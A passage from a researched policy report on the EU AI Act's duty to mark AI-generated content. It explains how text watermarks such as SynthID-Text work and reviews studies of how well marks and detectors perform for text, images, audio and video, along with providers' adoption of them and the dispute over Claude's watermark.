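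Small and medium-sized firms, and companies slightly above that size, can also keep simpler compliance documents and offer less extensive training, in proportion to their resources. They are not exempt from the two layers or the tests. Whether a provider can charge heavy users of its detector depends on how many people use its AI system, not on the size of the company, so a large company with an unpopular product could qualify.

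### The label for deployers

The second section of the Code covers the deployers' labels, which the transition did not delay. Signatories use the free EU icon or an equivalent label whose main element is the letters "AI". The icon has versions for generated and modified content, and a basic version to which deployers can add their own explanation. In user tests in several member states, people understood icons with an added word such as "modified" better than those without. The label must be noticeable without a click, for instance in the corner of a picture or near the headline of a text. In a video, it appears at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals. A sound recording normally begins with a short spoken notice. Films and other evidently creative works can put the label somewhere less intrusive, such as the credits. A publisher that relies on the exception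 for human-reviewed text must name whoever has editorial responsibility and describe its review process, but need not document the review of each article. Media companies can use their existing editorial procedures.

### Quick changes and longer projects

A provider can meet some commitments within days or weeks. It can change its terms of use to prohibit removing metadata, stop its own software from deleting existing records, and write down who is responsible for compliance. Adding signed metadata to images probably takes somewhat longer because the provider has to obtain certificates and protect its keys, but it can use an existing standard and does not have to change its model.

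Watermarking is a larger project, even for a company that buys the technique from a specialist. A provider of images, music and video has to test the watermark separately on each type, against the many kinds of processing the Code lists. A provider of text may have to repeat the tests in every language it offers, which could easily take months.

The public detector also takes more work to build than a simple upload page, because it has to combine the results for different marks, handle large numbers of requests, delete uploads and issue signed results. A company that already has a reliable watermark could probably build one within a few months.

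Interoperability is the hardest commitment to schedule because a provider needs other companies to finish it. A provider can design a signpost alone, but it is useful only if other companies' tools can read it. A shared detector requires competitors to agree on who runs it, who pays for it and how much each reveals about its watermark.

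## How well marking works in text, images, audio and video

CCIA Europe wanted legislators to postpone the duty to mark text until effective techniques existed. Images, audio and video raise the same question of whether providers could meet the marking duty by August or December 2026 with the technology they had. Article 50(2) requires marks to work well only as far as this is technically feasible, so a technique can be imperfect, but it must find marked content often enough to be useful and rarely flag anything else. Providers must also be able to install and test it before the deadline.

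Text is the hardest case. An answer in a chat window cannot carry metadata, so everything depends on the watermark.

### How SynthID-Text marks a passage

Google developed SynthID-Text and has used it in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. The software watermarks text by influencing the choice between words that the model could have used anyway, without adding hidden characters. Google published the method and released the software, so outsiders can test it. Anthropic bases the watermark in its newer Claude models on the same approach.

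A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. In its simplest version, SynthID-Text changes the draw as follows:

1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding tokens, usually four, to calculate a seed. The seed looks random, but anyone with the key and the text can calculate it again.
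2. From the seed, the software gives every token a value of 0 or 1. Without the key, these values look like coin tosses.
3. The software draws two candidates from the model's probabilities instead of one. Both can be the same token.
4. A candidate with the value 1 beats a candidate with the value 0 and goes into the text. If the values are equal, chance decides.
5. At the next token, the preceding four tokens have changed, so the software calculates new values.

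Suppose a model has written "After the storm, the street was" and considers "flooded" and "underwater" equally likely. If the key gives "flooded" a 1 and "underwater" a 0, "flooded" wins unless both draws produce "underwater", so its chance rises from 50% to 75%. In another sentence, the key may give "underwater" the 1. Readers don't notice, because both words fit and the favoured word keeps changing.

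The full version is a tournament with several rounds, or layers. It starts with more candidates, and the winners of each round meet in the next, where the software compares new values. With more layers, the key has a stronger influence on which token wins. A provider can also choose a setting in which each token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible values. A single answer then reads as naturally as it would without the watermark, but several answers to the same question may be more alike.

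The detector needs the same key. It goes through a passage, recalculates the value of each token from the tokens before it, and takes the average. The average is close to 0.5 in unmarked text, where about half the values are 1, and higher in marked text. Because a short passage can have a high average by chance, the detector compares the average with a threshold that depends on the length of the passage.

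### How much text a detector needs

Delbianco and colleagues calculate the expected value of the chosen token in a tournament with one layer. Let C be the probability that two draws of the next token agree. If they agree, there is nothing to choose between, and the token has the value 1 with probability 1/2. If they differ, at least one has the value 1 with probability 3/4. The expected value is therefore C/2 + 3(1−C)/4, which equals 1/2 + (1−C)/4, where the second term is the signal.

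In the example of the flooded street, C is 0.5 and the signal is 0.125, so a text full of such choices would average 0.625 instead of 0.5. If the model is 95% sure of one word and gives the other 5%, C rises to 0.905 and the signal falls to about 0.024. If only one word is possible, there is no signal. Better engineering cannot change this, because the watermark depends on the model having a choice.

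Delbianco and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector wrongly reports at most 1% of unmarked texts as marked. For a passage of n tokens, the threshold is 0.5 + √(ln 100 / 2n), which falls as the text gets longer. With a signal of 0.125, the average for a marked text reaches the threshold at about 148 tokens, or roughly 110 English words.

Editing weakens the signal quickly because each token's value depends on the token itself and on the h earlier tokens used with the key. If h is 4, replacing one token can spoil five values. If someone replaces a share d of the tokens at random, the share of values that survive is (1−d)^(h+1). Replacing one token in ten therefore leaves 0.9^5, or 59%, of the values intact. The detector cannot separate the spoiled values from the rest, so they dilute the average and reduce the signal from 0.125 to about 0.074. The required length grows with the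 inverse square of the signal, to about 423 tokens.

The table applies the same formulas to other cases. "Tokens needed" is the length at which the average signal reaches the threshold for 1% false alarms.

| The model's choice at each step | Earlier tokens the key reads | Tokens replaced | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely words | 4 | None | 148 |
| Two equally likely words | 4 | 10% | 423 |
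| Two equally likely words | 4 | 20% | 1,373 |
| Two equally likely words | 1 | 10% | 225 |
| One word at 95%, another at 5% | 4 | None | 4,083 |

The Code's threshold of 200 tokens is near the lower limit of what can work, according to these figures. Unedited texts of 200 tokens score above the detection threshold on average, but replacing about six tokens at random lowers the average to that threshold, so roughly half of the marked texts fall short of it. A less cautious formula in the same paper gives the length needed to detect 95% of marked texts as about 253 tokens for unedited text and 724 after one token in ten has changed.

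The deployed systems use more layers and should produce a stronger signal. The gain is hard to calculate because each layer changes the probabilities for the next, so their contributions cannot be added up. Random replacement is also a crude model of editing. A person who rewrites one sentence spoils fewer values than someone who changes the same number of words throughout the text. The model therefore shows why length, predictability and editing matter, but it does not predict how well the detectors for Gemini or Claude perform.

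Delbianco and colleagues also simulated a detector that can return "inconclusive". With one token in ten replaced, it recognised 24% of marked texts at 200 tokens and 90% at 3,200. About two-thirds of the 200-token texts were inconclusive. When the researchers calibrated the detector on clean text and then gave it texts with 15% of the tokens replaced, it wrongly returned "not supported" for between 80% and almost 100% of the marked texts, compared with about 10% when the calibration matched the editing. A provider that tests only fresh output from its own model could therefore release a detector that fails on most texts people submit.

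The fourth row of the table shows a design trade-off. In *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, Souverain (2025) explains that the more earlier tokens a key reads, the harder the watermark is to imitate, but the easier it is to lose when someone rewords the text. Souverain compared the main families of text watermarks and concluded that none yet met all four of the AI Act's criteria.

That conclusion is weaker evidence against the deadline than it seems. Souverain left interoperability out of his comparison because researchers had hardly measured it, and he took "effective" to mean that marking preserves the quality of the model's output. The Commission's Guidelines, published eight months later, use the word to mean that people can tell marked content from other content. He also assessed each technique on its own merits, without the law's allowance for technical feasibility.

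### Tests of prose and code

The most useful measurements come from *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026). Users cannot switch off the watermark in commercial chatbots, so outsiders cannot compare the same product with and without it. The researchers instead applied the public version of SynthID-Text to two models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using the setting meant to leave the quality of each answer unchanged.

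For prose, each model answered 500 open questions three times: once with the watermark, once without it but with the same random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices), and once without it and with a different seed, to measure how much ordinary answers vary. The researchers decided in advance the largest difference they would count as equivalent.

The watermark made no meaningful difference to text quality. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising another model finds a text, fell by 0.3% on both Gemma and Llama, well within the permitted 5%. Changing only the seed moved it by 1.5% on Llama. In a blind comparison of marked and unmarked answers, a third model rated most pairs a tie. The marked answers had a win rate of 50.1% on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama. Google had reported a similar result from nearly 20 million Gemini responses, but it ran that comparison itself and published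 only totals.

For code, the researchers generated ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems. On Gemma, 61.8% of the marked solutions passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of the unmarked ones. On Llama, the marked solutions did worse, at 60.7% against 63.8%. That difference is small but too large to be explained by chance, and its range of uncertainty extends slightly beyond the five-point limit the researchers had set.

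The detection results were weaker than the quality results. Set to falsely flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector recognised 39% of marked 200-token prose passages on both models. At 400 tokens it recognised 59% on Gemma and 56% on Llama. If a newspaper checked 1,000 texts of 200 tokens, 100 of them marked, the detector would at these rates find 39 of the marked texts, miss 61, and falsely flag nine of the others. About four out of five positive results would be right. If only ten of the texts were marked, most positive results would be wrong.

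The detector was barely better than guessing on code. Its AUROC was 0.55 on Gemma and 0.57 on Llama, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 for full-length prose. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a marked sample a higher score than an unmarked one, so guessing would score 0.5. Code leaves the model little choice of what to write next, and most of the solutions were short. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

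Nemecek and colleagues treat code as covered by the marking duty, but the Commission's Guidelines exclude it. The poor results for code are therefore not a reason to object to the deadline. They do suggest problems with marking other predictable text that the duty covers, such as short factual answers and filled-in forms. A provider may have good reason to switch the watermark off where few wordings are plausible, and outsiders cannot tell whether it does so or how much of its output is affected.

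The tests probably understate what a provider can achieve, because the researchers scored the texts with a simple average rather than the trained detector Google also distributes, and a provider can choose a setting with a stronger signal. On the other hand, they tested unedited English text. On these results, the watermark is usable for long prose but not reliable for an ordinary chat answer.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

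People who argue that watermarking text is futile often cite two theoretical results. The first is a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues, which Delbianco and colleagues summarise. It shows that no watermark can both preserve quality and resist removal in every case if an attacker can judge a text's quality and produce altered versions of it.

The proof rules out any guarantee that a watermark can't be removed, but it doesn't show that existing watermarks fail in ordinary use. Most people who copy a chatbot's answer into an email are not trying to remove a watermark. Article 50(2) does not require marks that nobody could ever remove, so the proof is not a good objection to it.

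Sadasivan and colleagues proved a different limit in work published in 2025. It depends on d, the distance between the distributions of human-written and machine-written text, which ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. The AUROC of any detector is at most 1/2 + d − d²/2, which is 0.68 when d is 0.2 and 0.875 when d is 0.5.

This mainly limits software that tries to recognise AI writing from its style, because d shrinks as models write more like people. A watermark increases the distance between marked and unmarked text, but editing reduces it again, and the provider can increase it only so far before the writing gets worse. The formula therefore supports marking text over guessing from style, but it also confirms that heavily edited text may become impossible to identify.

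### Translation, other languages and mixed authorship

Translation may be the weakest point of text watermarks in the EU, where people regularly translate texts between 24 official languages, often without intending to hide anything. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection of common text watermarks falls to nearly chance level after translation, and that the major test suites for these watermarks use only English.

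The language of the original text also matters. Models often split words in other scripts into more tokens than English words, so the same message can have a different length and a different watermark signal in Greek or Bulgarian. The watermark may still work in those languages, but an error rate measured in English may not apply, so a provider has to test each language it offers, which takes time.

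Text that a person writes and an AI system then improves poses a further difficulty. The Guidelines do not require marking for grammar corrections, but a model that watermarks all its output may mark the corrected text anyway. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues cite research on essays written with only permitted AI help. In that research, essays by non-native English speakers carried stronger watermark signals than those by native speakers, because the AI system changed more of the non-native speakers' words. A teacher who treats the mark as proof of cheating would accuse non-native students more often.

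Longer deadlines would not solve these problems. Nobody who asked for more time gave a reason to expect that by February or August 2027 watermarks would survive translation. Short and predictable texts will remain hard to mark as long as watermarking depends on choosing between words. The sensible response is to limit the duty where marks do not work, as the Code does for text under 200 tokens, and to explain the detector's limits to its users.

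For free-form text, the evidence supports a December deadline. Providers had a published method that did little or no harm to quality, so the technology did not justify waiting until 2027. August was too early for many existing chatbots, because the 200-token threshold was not final until June and the mark needs testing in every language. A company that depends on another company's model could need longer still to get access to a working watermark. Text in a Word file or PDF can also carry signed metadata, which was feasible by August.

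### The Commission's three studies

The European Commission paid independent experts to assess marking techniques for text, audio, and images and video. It published the results as *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026) on 8 May, the day after the political agreement. The studies were meant to give the Code a technical basis, but most providers could not read them until the last three months before the original deadline.

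*AI providers see preparatory work for EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 29 August 2025 that leading AI companies had seen the preliminary results. No single technique met the legal requirements, and the experts recommended combining several. These companies therefore had eleven months' notice that one mark would probably not be enough. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, had already judged in 2024 that existing techniques were insufficient for all four types of content.

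In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, Puccetti (2026) considers existing methods close to meeting each requirement individually, but no single technique meets them all at once. A watermark that survives editing also survives edits that change the text's meaning, which can make a provider appear responsible for words its model never wrote. Signed metadata prevents such forgery but is easily lost. Using both helps but does not fully remove either weakness.

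Puccetti also finds that the methods do not noticeably reduce the quality of the text and cost little to run compared with the AI models themselves. The low cost undermines one possible argument for delay, since Article 50(2) lets providers take cost into account. He recommends watermarks and metadata for general writing tools, but only metadata for sensitive material such as medical documents.

The studies agree that interoperability is the least developed of the four qualities. According to Puccetti, no text technique can achieve it unless providers agree among themselves and with the authorities. One of his proposals is a central service that first checks a submitted text for signed metadata and then queries each participating provider's detector. The technology for this exists, but somebody has to organise it. This is a reason to allow more time for connecting the detectors, as the Code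 does by setting a date of 2 February 2027, but not for applying the marks.

*Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that Article 50(2) conflicts with the way generative AI works, and that providers cannot comply by adding marking to finished systems. One example is synthetic data for training other AI models. If many training images carry the same watermark, the new model may learn the watermark as if it were part of the subject. Another is automated fact-checking, where editors and AI systems revise the same text so often that nobody can separate their contributions.

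The paper's argument depends partly on reading Article 50(2) as requiring a label that people can see in addition to the machine-readable mark. But the Commission considers an imperceptible mark enough for the provider, which removes the supposed conflict between marks for people and marks for machines. The Guidelines also exclude communication between machines, although it is less clear whether this covers every set of training data.

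The fact-checking example is stronger, because a watermark in an article that several people have revised may reveal that AI was involved, but not which sentences it wrote. However, the law requires providers to make AI-generated or manipulated content detectable, not to measure each author's share. Schmitt and colleagues identify limits on what people can learn from a mark, but these limits would be the same in August 2026 and August 2027.

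### Images

Image providers could use signed metadata, which does not change the picture, long before the deadline. Fritz (2026) notes in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* that companies such as Adobe had already built it into their products.

The main weakness of metadata marking is that the metadata can be removed after a picture is downloaded. Fritz writes that many social networks delete metadata to save bandwidth or protect privacy. A C2PA record often exceeds 10 kilobytes and can be larger than a small picture, which gives image hosts a reason to remove it. Fritz gives no loss rate for individual platforms, so his study does not establish how many marked pictures still have their metadata when people see them.

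He also criticises C2PA itself because it does not require anyone to verify that the signed information is true, and it accepts signatures made with expired or even revoked certificates. These weaknesses matter when the standard is used to prove where a photograph came from. They matter less for Article 50(2), because a provider that marks its own output has little reason to lie about having used AI.

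For an existing product, it is easier to watermark pictures after generation because the model doesn't have to change. Building the watermark into the generator can affect the pictures. Tree-Ring, for example, lowers their quality and makes them less varied. The newer PRC watermark avoids this by using a different pattern for each picture.

Fritz calls current watermarks "moderately robust". Good ones withstand ordinary resizing, cropping and compression, but heavy cropping or repeated strong compression can destroy them. The false alarm rate should be close to zero, because an unmarked picture is very unlikely to contain the right pattern by chance. Fritz based these judgements on published research and companies' own reports, including Google's claims about SynthID for images. He found too little public information about SynthID for images to assess it properly.

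Schmitt and colleagues are more negative and write that compression, resizing, cropping and format changes often damage watermarks. The technique used partly explains the difference. The simplest watermarks overwrite the least important digits of each pixel, and even slight resizing can erase them. Newer ones use neural networks trained on compressed and cropped pictures to put the signal where it is more likely to survive. A provider that chose the simplest method could therefore have formally complied by August with a mark that disappeared the first time the image was uploaded.

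Fritz found no unified benchmark for image watermarks and little experience with how they perform outside the laboratory. He proposes testing detection after JPEG compression at two quality levels, blurring, resizing and cropping to the central 80% of the image. A provider with a working detector could run these tests within days, so it could choose a reasonable watermark without an official benchmark.

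People can still deliberately remove watermarks. Fritz doubts that any method can be completely robust against this, and expects both watermarks and attacks to keep improving. He reports no general success rate for attackers, and a rate for one watermark would be a poor guide to the rate for another. Attackers would still exist in 2027, which is more relevant to a deadline than their success rate.

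Software that recognises unmarked AI pictures could have helped investigators during a longer delay, but it is a poor substitute for marking. Fritz reports that such detectors often reach 80% to 99% accuracy when the test pictures resemble those they were trained on. Their accuracy drops when the pictures come from a new generator or somebody alters them slightly.

The evidence supports the August 2026 deadline for images. Signed metadata was ready, and once an image was generated, providers could add watermarks that survive common processing. The extra months until December were useful for testing older products and building public detectors, but the state of the technology did not require them, let alone a delay until August 2027.

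### Audio

For audio, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that metadata is ready for immediate use in existing production if companies adopt common standards. Metadata adds no noise to the recording, and signing a file usually takes only milliseconds. But converting or compressing the file breaks the signature, and both happen constantly to music and voice messages.

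Serra and colleagues compare two watermarks whose software is freely available. Audiowmark, from 2018, changes selected frequencies according to fixed rules and runs on an ordinary laptop. AudioSeal, from 2024, uses neural networks and often needs a graphics processor to work in real time. Providers can apply either watermark to a finished recording without changing the system that generated it, so both suit products already on the market.

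On clean recordings, both watermarks come close to 100% accuracy. The techniques differ more after ordinary processing. A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues measured the share of the hidden message that the detector read incorrectly. For Audiowmark, this share rose from about 3% without processing to about 14% after common changes to the sound. For WavMark, the team's own neural watermark, it was about 0.5% under similar conditions. AudioSeal's developers later reported that their system recognised marked recordings more accurately than WavMark under a wider range of changes.

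The developers of the newer systems ran these comparisons, which is a reason for some caution. Even with an error rate of 14%, a detector may still be able to establish that the mark is present, which is all Article 50(2) requires, although the exact message may be damaged. About 18 of the 128 bits in Audiowmark's message would be wrong, compared with about 64 if the detector were reading pure noise.

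Serra and colleagues also report that none of the available audio watermarks reliably survived when a loudspeaker played the sound and a microphone recorded it again. This happens when someone films a television or records a voice message with another phone, and the Code calls for signatories to test for it. Deliberate attacks succeeded against both traditional and neural watermarks, although the paper gives no overall success rate.

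A stronger watermark would help, but it would also be easier to hear. Serra and colleagues compare the small loss of quality from Audiowmark with that from MP3 compression. Listeners rated AudioSeal highly, although careful listeners could still tell marked recordings from the originals. Such differences may matter more to a music service than to a company that generates telephone announcements.

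Audio is also the only type of content for which a major test suite has examined different groups of speakers. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek et al.) describes how AudioMarkBench tested watermarks in 25 languages. After some changes to the sound, detectors wrongly found a mark more often in women's voices than in men's. The rate of missed marks was also unusual for a few languages, including Georgian, depending on the watermark. A provider that tested only recordings of men speaking English would not notice either problem.

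For audio as a whole, the evidence supports the December deadline. Providers could have started adding metadata in August and installed the free watermarks by then. But results varied so much between techniques, voices and kinds of processing that choosing a watermark and testing it properly could reasonably take several months after the final Code. Serra and colleagues think wide adoption will depend on common standards and certification. Those would make detectors easier to connect and compare, but a provider can mark its recordings without them.

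### Video

Video can carry the same signed metadata as images, and loses it in much the same way. A provider can also put an image watermark into each frame, but the watermark has to survive video compression, which discards detail and stores many frames only as changes from their neighbours. Marking every frame can also be slow for long, high-resolution videos.

According to Fritz, developers designed most video watermarks to protect copyright and never tested whether they were suitable for identifying AI-generated content. VideoSeal, which is freely available, is one of the few exceptions. To save time, it marks one frame at regular intervals and spreads the signal to the frames in between. In its developers' tests, it survived compression and geometric changes better than image watermarks adapted for video.

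VideoSeal's watermark can become faintly visible in plain areas or fast movement, and it is harder to detect when the picture is strongly distorted. Researchers have tested most video watermarking methods only on short clips, and heavy compression combined with changes in shape defeats many of them. Google has presented SynthID as suitable for video too, but Fritz again found too little information to judge it.

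Fritz finished his study in October 2025, ten months before the original deadline and fourteen months before the new one. Video generation was developing quickly, and watermarks may have improved since then too. But a provider planning its work in early 2026 had much less evidence for video than for still images.

The technical case for a later date is strongest for video. Signed metadata was feasible by August, and the soundtrack could carry an audio watermark by December. The evidence from 2025 would have justified the Commission's date of 2 February 2027 for watermarking the video frames, especially for providers of long or high-resolution videos. But it did not justify postponing the entire duty, because the feasibility limit lets a provider start with the best available watermark and replace it later.

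## What providers have done and who enforces the duty

Providers had usable techniques for marking most content by December 2026. This does not establish whether the four extra months led them to mark more of it, or whether the public can check the marks. A 2025 survey provides a starting point for images.

### Marking in 2025

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 popular image generators before the duty applied. They chose them through Google Search, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They asked each system for at least two pictures, a neutral one of a PhD student and an obvious deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused to show Trump, they asked for a flood in Maastricht instead. They then searched the files for metadata, ran publicly available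 watermark detectors, and read the companies' documentation.

They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%. Five of the 19 marked only some of their pictures. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used a watermark. Only Google's Gemini used both, as signatories to the Code of Practice are now expected to do. Nine systems added a visible label, but in five of them users could remove it or avoid it by paying.

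Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their pictures, but only 11 of the other 40 systems did. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs include a watermark with some of their models, yet the researchers could not find it in many of the products built on those models. This confirms the earlier concern that small providers cannot assume a supplier's watermark will reach the finished picture.

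The survey may have missed some watermarks, because outsiders cannot detect a watermark if its owner keeps the detector private. It also did not cover text, audio or video. But Rijsbosch and colleagues published their detection tool, so someone could repeat the test now that the transition period is over. That would be the most direct way to measure the duty's effect on images.

### Who signed the Code

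About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026. The European Commission's list of 18 November has 266 signatories. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. Indicator, a publication about online deception, counted 82 signatories of the provider section in August, so another 21 joined during the transition.

The provider section includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Black Forest Labs and the video company Synthesia, along with many small firms and the Barcelona Provincial Council. The notable absentees are xAI, Midjourney, Adobe, Stability AI, Amazon, Apple, TikTok and the audio companies ElevenLabs and Suno.

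A company may mark its content without signing. Of the eight companies with their own models that marked images in 2025, only Google and OpenAI are on the list of signatories. Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI are among those that have not signed, and they must still comply with Article 50(2) by other means. A signature is only a promise, and the list does not record whether a signatory has kept it.

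### Marks on new and existing systems

Google has watermarked text in its Gemini chatbot since 2024, before the deal gave providers extra months to start marking. In mid-2026 the blogger mvidmar wrote that Google's SynthID watermarks also covered images, audio and video, and that Google had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content in total. At that time no other company had a text watermark in regular use.

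Anthropic was the first large provider to introduce a text watermark because of the AI Act. It announced on 11 August that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark its text, according to *Claude now watermarks its text*, an article on the research group blog Blopig. The watermark is part of the model, so it also appears in other companies' products that use Claude. Users cannot switch it off, even outside the EU. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company did not yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark to one region.

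New Claude models carry the watermark from launch, even when they are added to an existing chatbot. Anthropic therefore avoids the question of whether a new model turns an older service into a new system. In August, it promised to add watermarks to its older models over the following months.

By 13 November Anthropic had done much of this work. Its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* then listed 18 models. Fourteen supported text watermarks in Anthropic's own products, text watermarks through cloud companies such as Amazon, and signed metadata in files. The other four were older models (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) and supported only one of the three.

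The transition period gave Anthropic time to mark the output of models already in use, such as Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. The work had complications, which supports the Commission's argument that retrofitting takes time. Sonnet 4.6 may not apply the watermark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how it selects words. For three of the models, the rollout on Amazon's cloud service was not due to finish until 10 November.

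The four incomplete models would be a problem under the AI Act only if Anthropic had not closed the gaps by 2 December and systems on the EU market still used those models to produce content the duty covers. The duty applies to the system, so a gap in a list of models does not prove a violation.

OpenAI had made more progress on marking images and audio than text. An August report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), described the company's two methods as C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks. OpenAI had extended them to audio and said that text would follow as standards matured.

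The deadline for marking ChatGPT's text was 2 December, because ChatGPT was on the market before August. Immature standards are a weak reason to miss it, since the law requires what is technically feasible and two competitors already watermark their text. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. Nemecek and colleagues report that it was concerned about wrongly flagged texts and about the effect on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI writing tools. Those concerns remain valid, but OpenAI is no longer free to decide whether to mark its text.

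Most public evidence about the other large companies concerns images made before the duty applied. In the 2025 survey, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Mistral's Le Chat used C2PA metadata, while xAI used ordinary metadata. Meta was not among the 50 systems, but it had said it used metadata, visible marks and an invisible watermark whose detector it did not share. By signing the Code, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral have also committed to watermarking longer texts. xAI has made no such commitment under the Code, though Article 50(2) applies to its text too.

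The AI Act was probably not the only reason providers added new marks in August. A California law with similar requirements took effect on the same day for AI providers with at least one million users. It applied to their existing products immediately, while the AI Act gives existing products until December. Indicator notes that some companies publicly committed to watermarking only after both laws had started to apply. It is hard to tell which law had more influence on a company that sells in both places.

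### The dispute over Claude's watermark

Google's text watermark had attracted little attention for two years, but Anthropic's announcement caused an immediate backlash, and some users cancelled their subscriptions. A program that supposedly removes the watermark received more than ten thousand endorsements within a week on GitHub, a website for sharing software, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

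Users complained most about quality, and some feared that the watermark would damage computer code. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* objects that AI companies treat words as interchangeable. This is a fair criticism of how companies judge writing. But Claude already chose at random between plausible words before it had a watermark, so a reader who dislikes a word in the watermarked text might have disliked the unmarked choice just as much.

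Anthropic replied that its internal tests had found no effect on content, creativity or readability. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), citing Euractiv, reports that two of the Code's co-chairs also defended watermarking. Kalina Bontcheva of the University of Sheffield said that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers. Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa agreed, and a Commission spokesperson also rejected the complaint.

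Bontcheva's answer is a better defence of the Code than of Claude, because Anthropic says it watermarks all text from supported models, including short answers. Tests of the public version of SynthID-Text showed no meaningful loss of quality in prose, which is better evidence than assurances from Anthropic or the Code's drafters.

Other critics accepted the quality claims but objected to marking text that people had mostly written themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a communications team that tidies up a press release with Claude and ends up with an AI signature on it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that the AI Act exempts proofreading and that a publisher can leave a fully AI-written article unlabelled.

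The second half of that comparison confuses marks with labels. A publisher may not need to label an article that an editor has reviewed, but an article Claude wrote still carries a much stronger watermark than an email it only proofread. Anthropic explains that only the words Claude chooses can carry the signal, so a few corrected commas are usually too little to detect.

The criticism is stronger for translations, which the Commission lists among the exempt uses. Claude generates every word of a translation, so the translation is marked anyway. The detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude translated or heavily edited. Article 50(2) does not forbid providers from marking more than they must, but someone who treats a positive result as proof of authorship could wrong the person who wrote the original.

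Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, thinks users were right to be upset but chose the wrong target. In his view, the AI Act addresses a threat that never really materialised and mainly burdens people who use AI properly. He also considers Anthropic's approach broader than the law requires, though for understandable reasons. His point about the burden is convincing for text, because a dishonest user can have the text reworded while an honest one has no reason to. It is less convincing for realistic images and voices, where a mark can help expose a fake of a real person.

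The last major complaint was that the watermark secretly identifies users. Anthropic denies this and says neither the watermark nor its key contains information about a person, organisation or conversation. The published method does not encode such information either. But a company could give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by checking which key matches. Nemecek and colleagues explain that no outside test can rule this out.

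They sorted the claims about the watermark by the evidence needed to settle them. The table lists the main claims, updated to account for the detector that Anthropic has since offered to selected organisations.

| Claim about Claude's watermark | Evidence that would settle it | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| It adds hidden characters or extra tokens | The characters in the text and the number of tokens billed | Anyone |
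| It makes Claude's writing worse | Claude's answers with and without the watermark | Anthropic, unless it releases both versions |
| It survives light editing | Results from Claude's own detector on edited texts | Anthropic and organisations with access to the detector |
| It identifies the user | Records of how Anthropic assigns its keys | An independent auditor, if Anthropic allows one |

Outsiders have looked for hidden characters, and their findings agree with Anthropic's account. There was some reason for suspicion, because users had found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output in 2025, which OpenAI called a by-product of training. Anthropic could settle much of the argument about quality by releasing matched answers, which Nemecek and colleagues say would cost little to produce. An audit of the keys is harder to arrange because no accredited body exists to do it.

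### Whether people can check the marks

In August, Indicator and the human-rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with many users, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, Mistral, ElevenLabs, Suno, TikTok and xAI's Grok. The two organisations left out Anthropic because it does not generate photorealistic images or video.

Seven of the 13 companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of those that did, only one had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator. This is the best outside evidence so far on whether marks are usable, and it is discouraging, because a provider's detector should at least find the marks in that provider's images.

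Indicator described the missing detectors as an apparent breach of current legal obligations. That may be right under the California law, but the AI Act gave providers of systems already on the market until December to offer detection. Signatories can also comply by publishing a specification instead of their own tool. The August results therefore cannot show who was in breach on 2 December, and some companies may have added or improved detectors by then.

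Access is more limited for text. As of November, anyone could use Anthropic's free tool to check files for its signed metadata, but its text detector was in private preview. Anthropic gave access only to regulators, the media and similar organisations, as the Code permits, and to businesses that needed to check their own output. Anthropic says it will expand access but gives no date.

Little had improved by the deadline. On 2 December, Byrne (2026) reported in the EUobserver article *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed an early version of this type of watermark in 2022, told Byrne he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detectors.

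Even a good public detector helps only people who think of using it. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, argues that someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Social networks and messaging apps could read the marks and show users a notice, but Article 50 does not require them to. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge told POLITICO that AI providers would have to work with platforms to make the marks visible. According to Uuk's summary, he also cited evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it, which gives platforms a commercial reason not to show the notice.

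### Which authority is responsible

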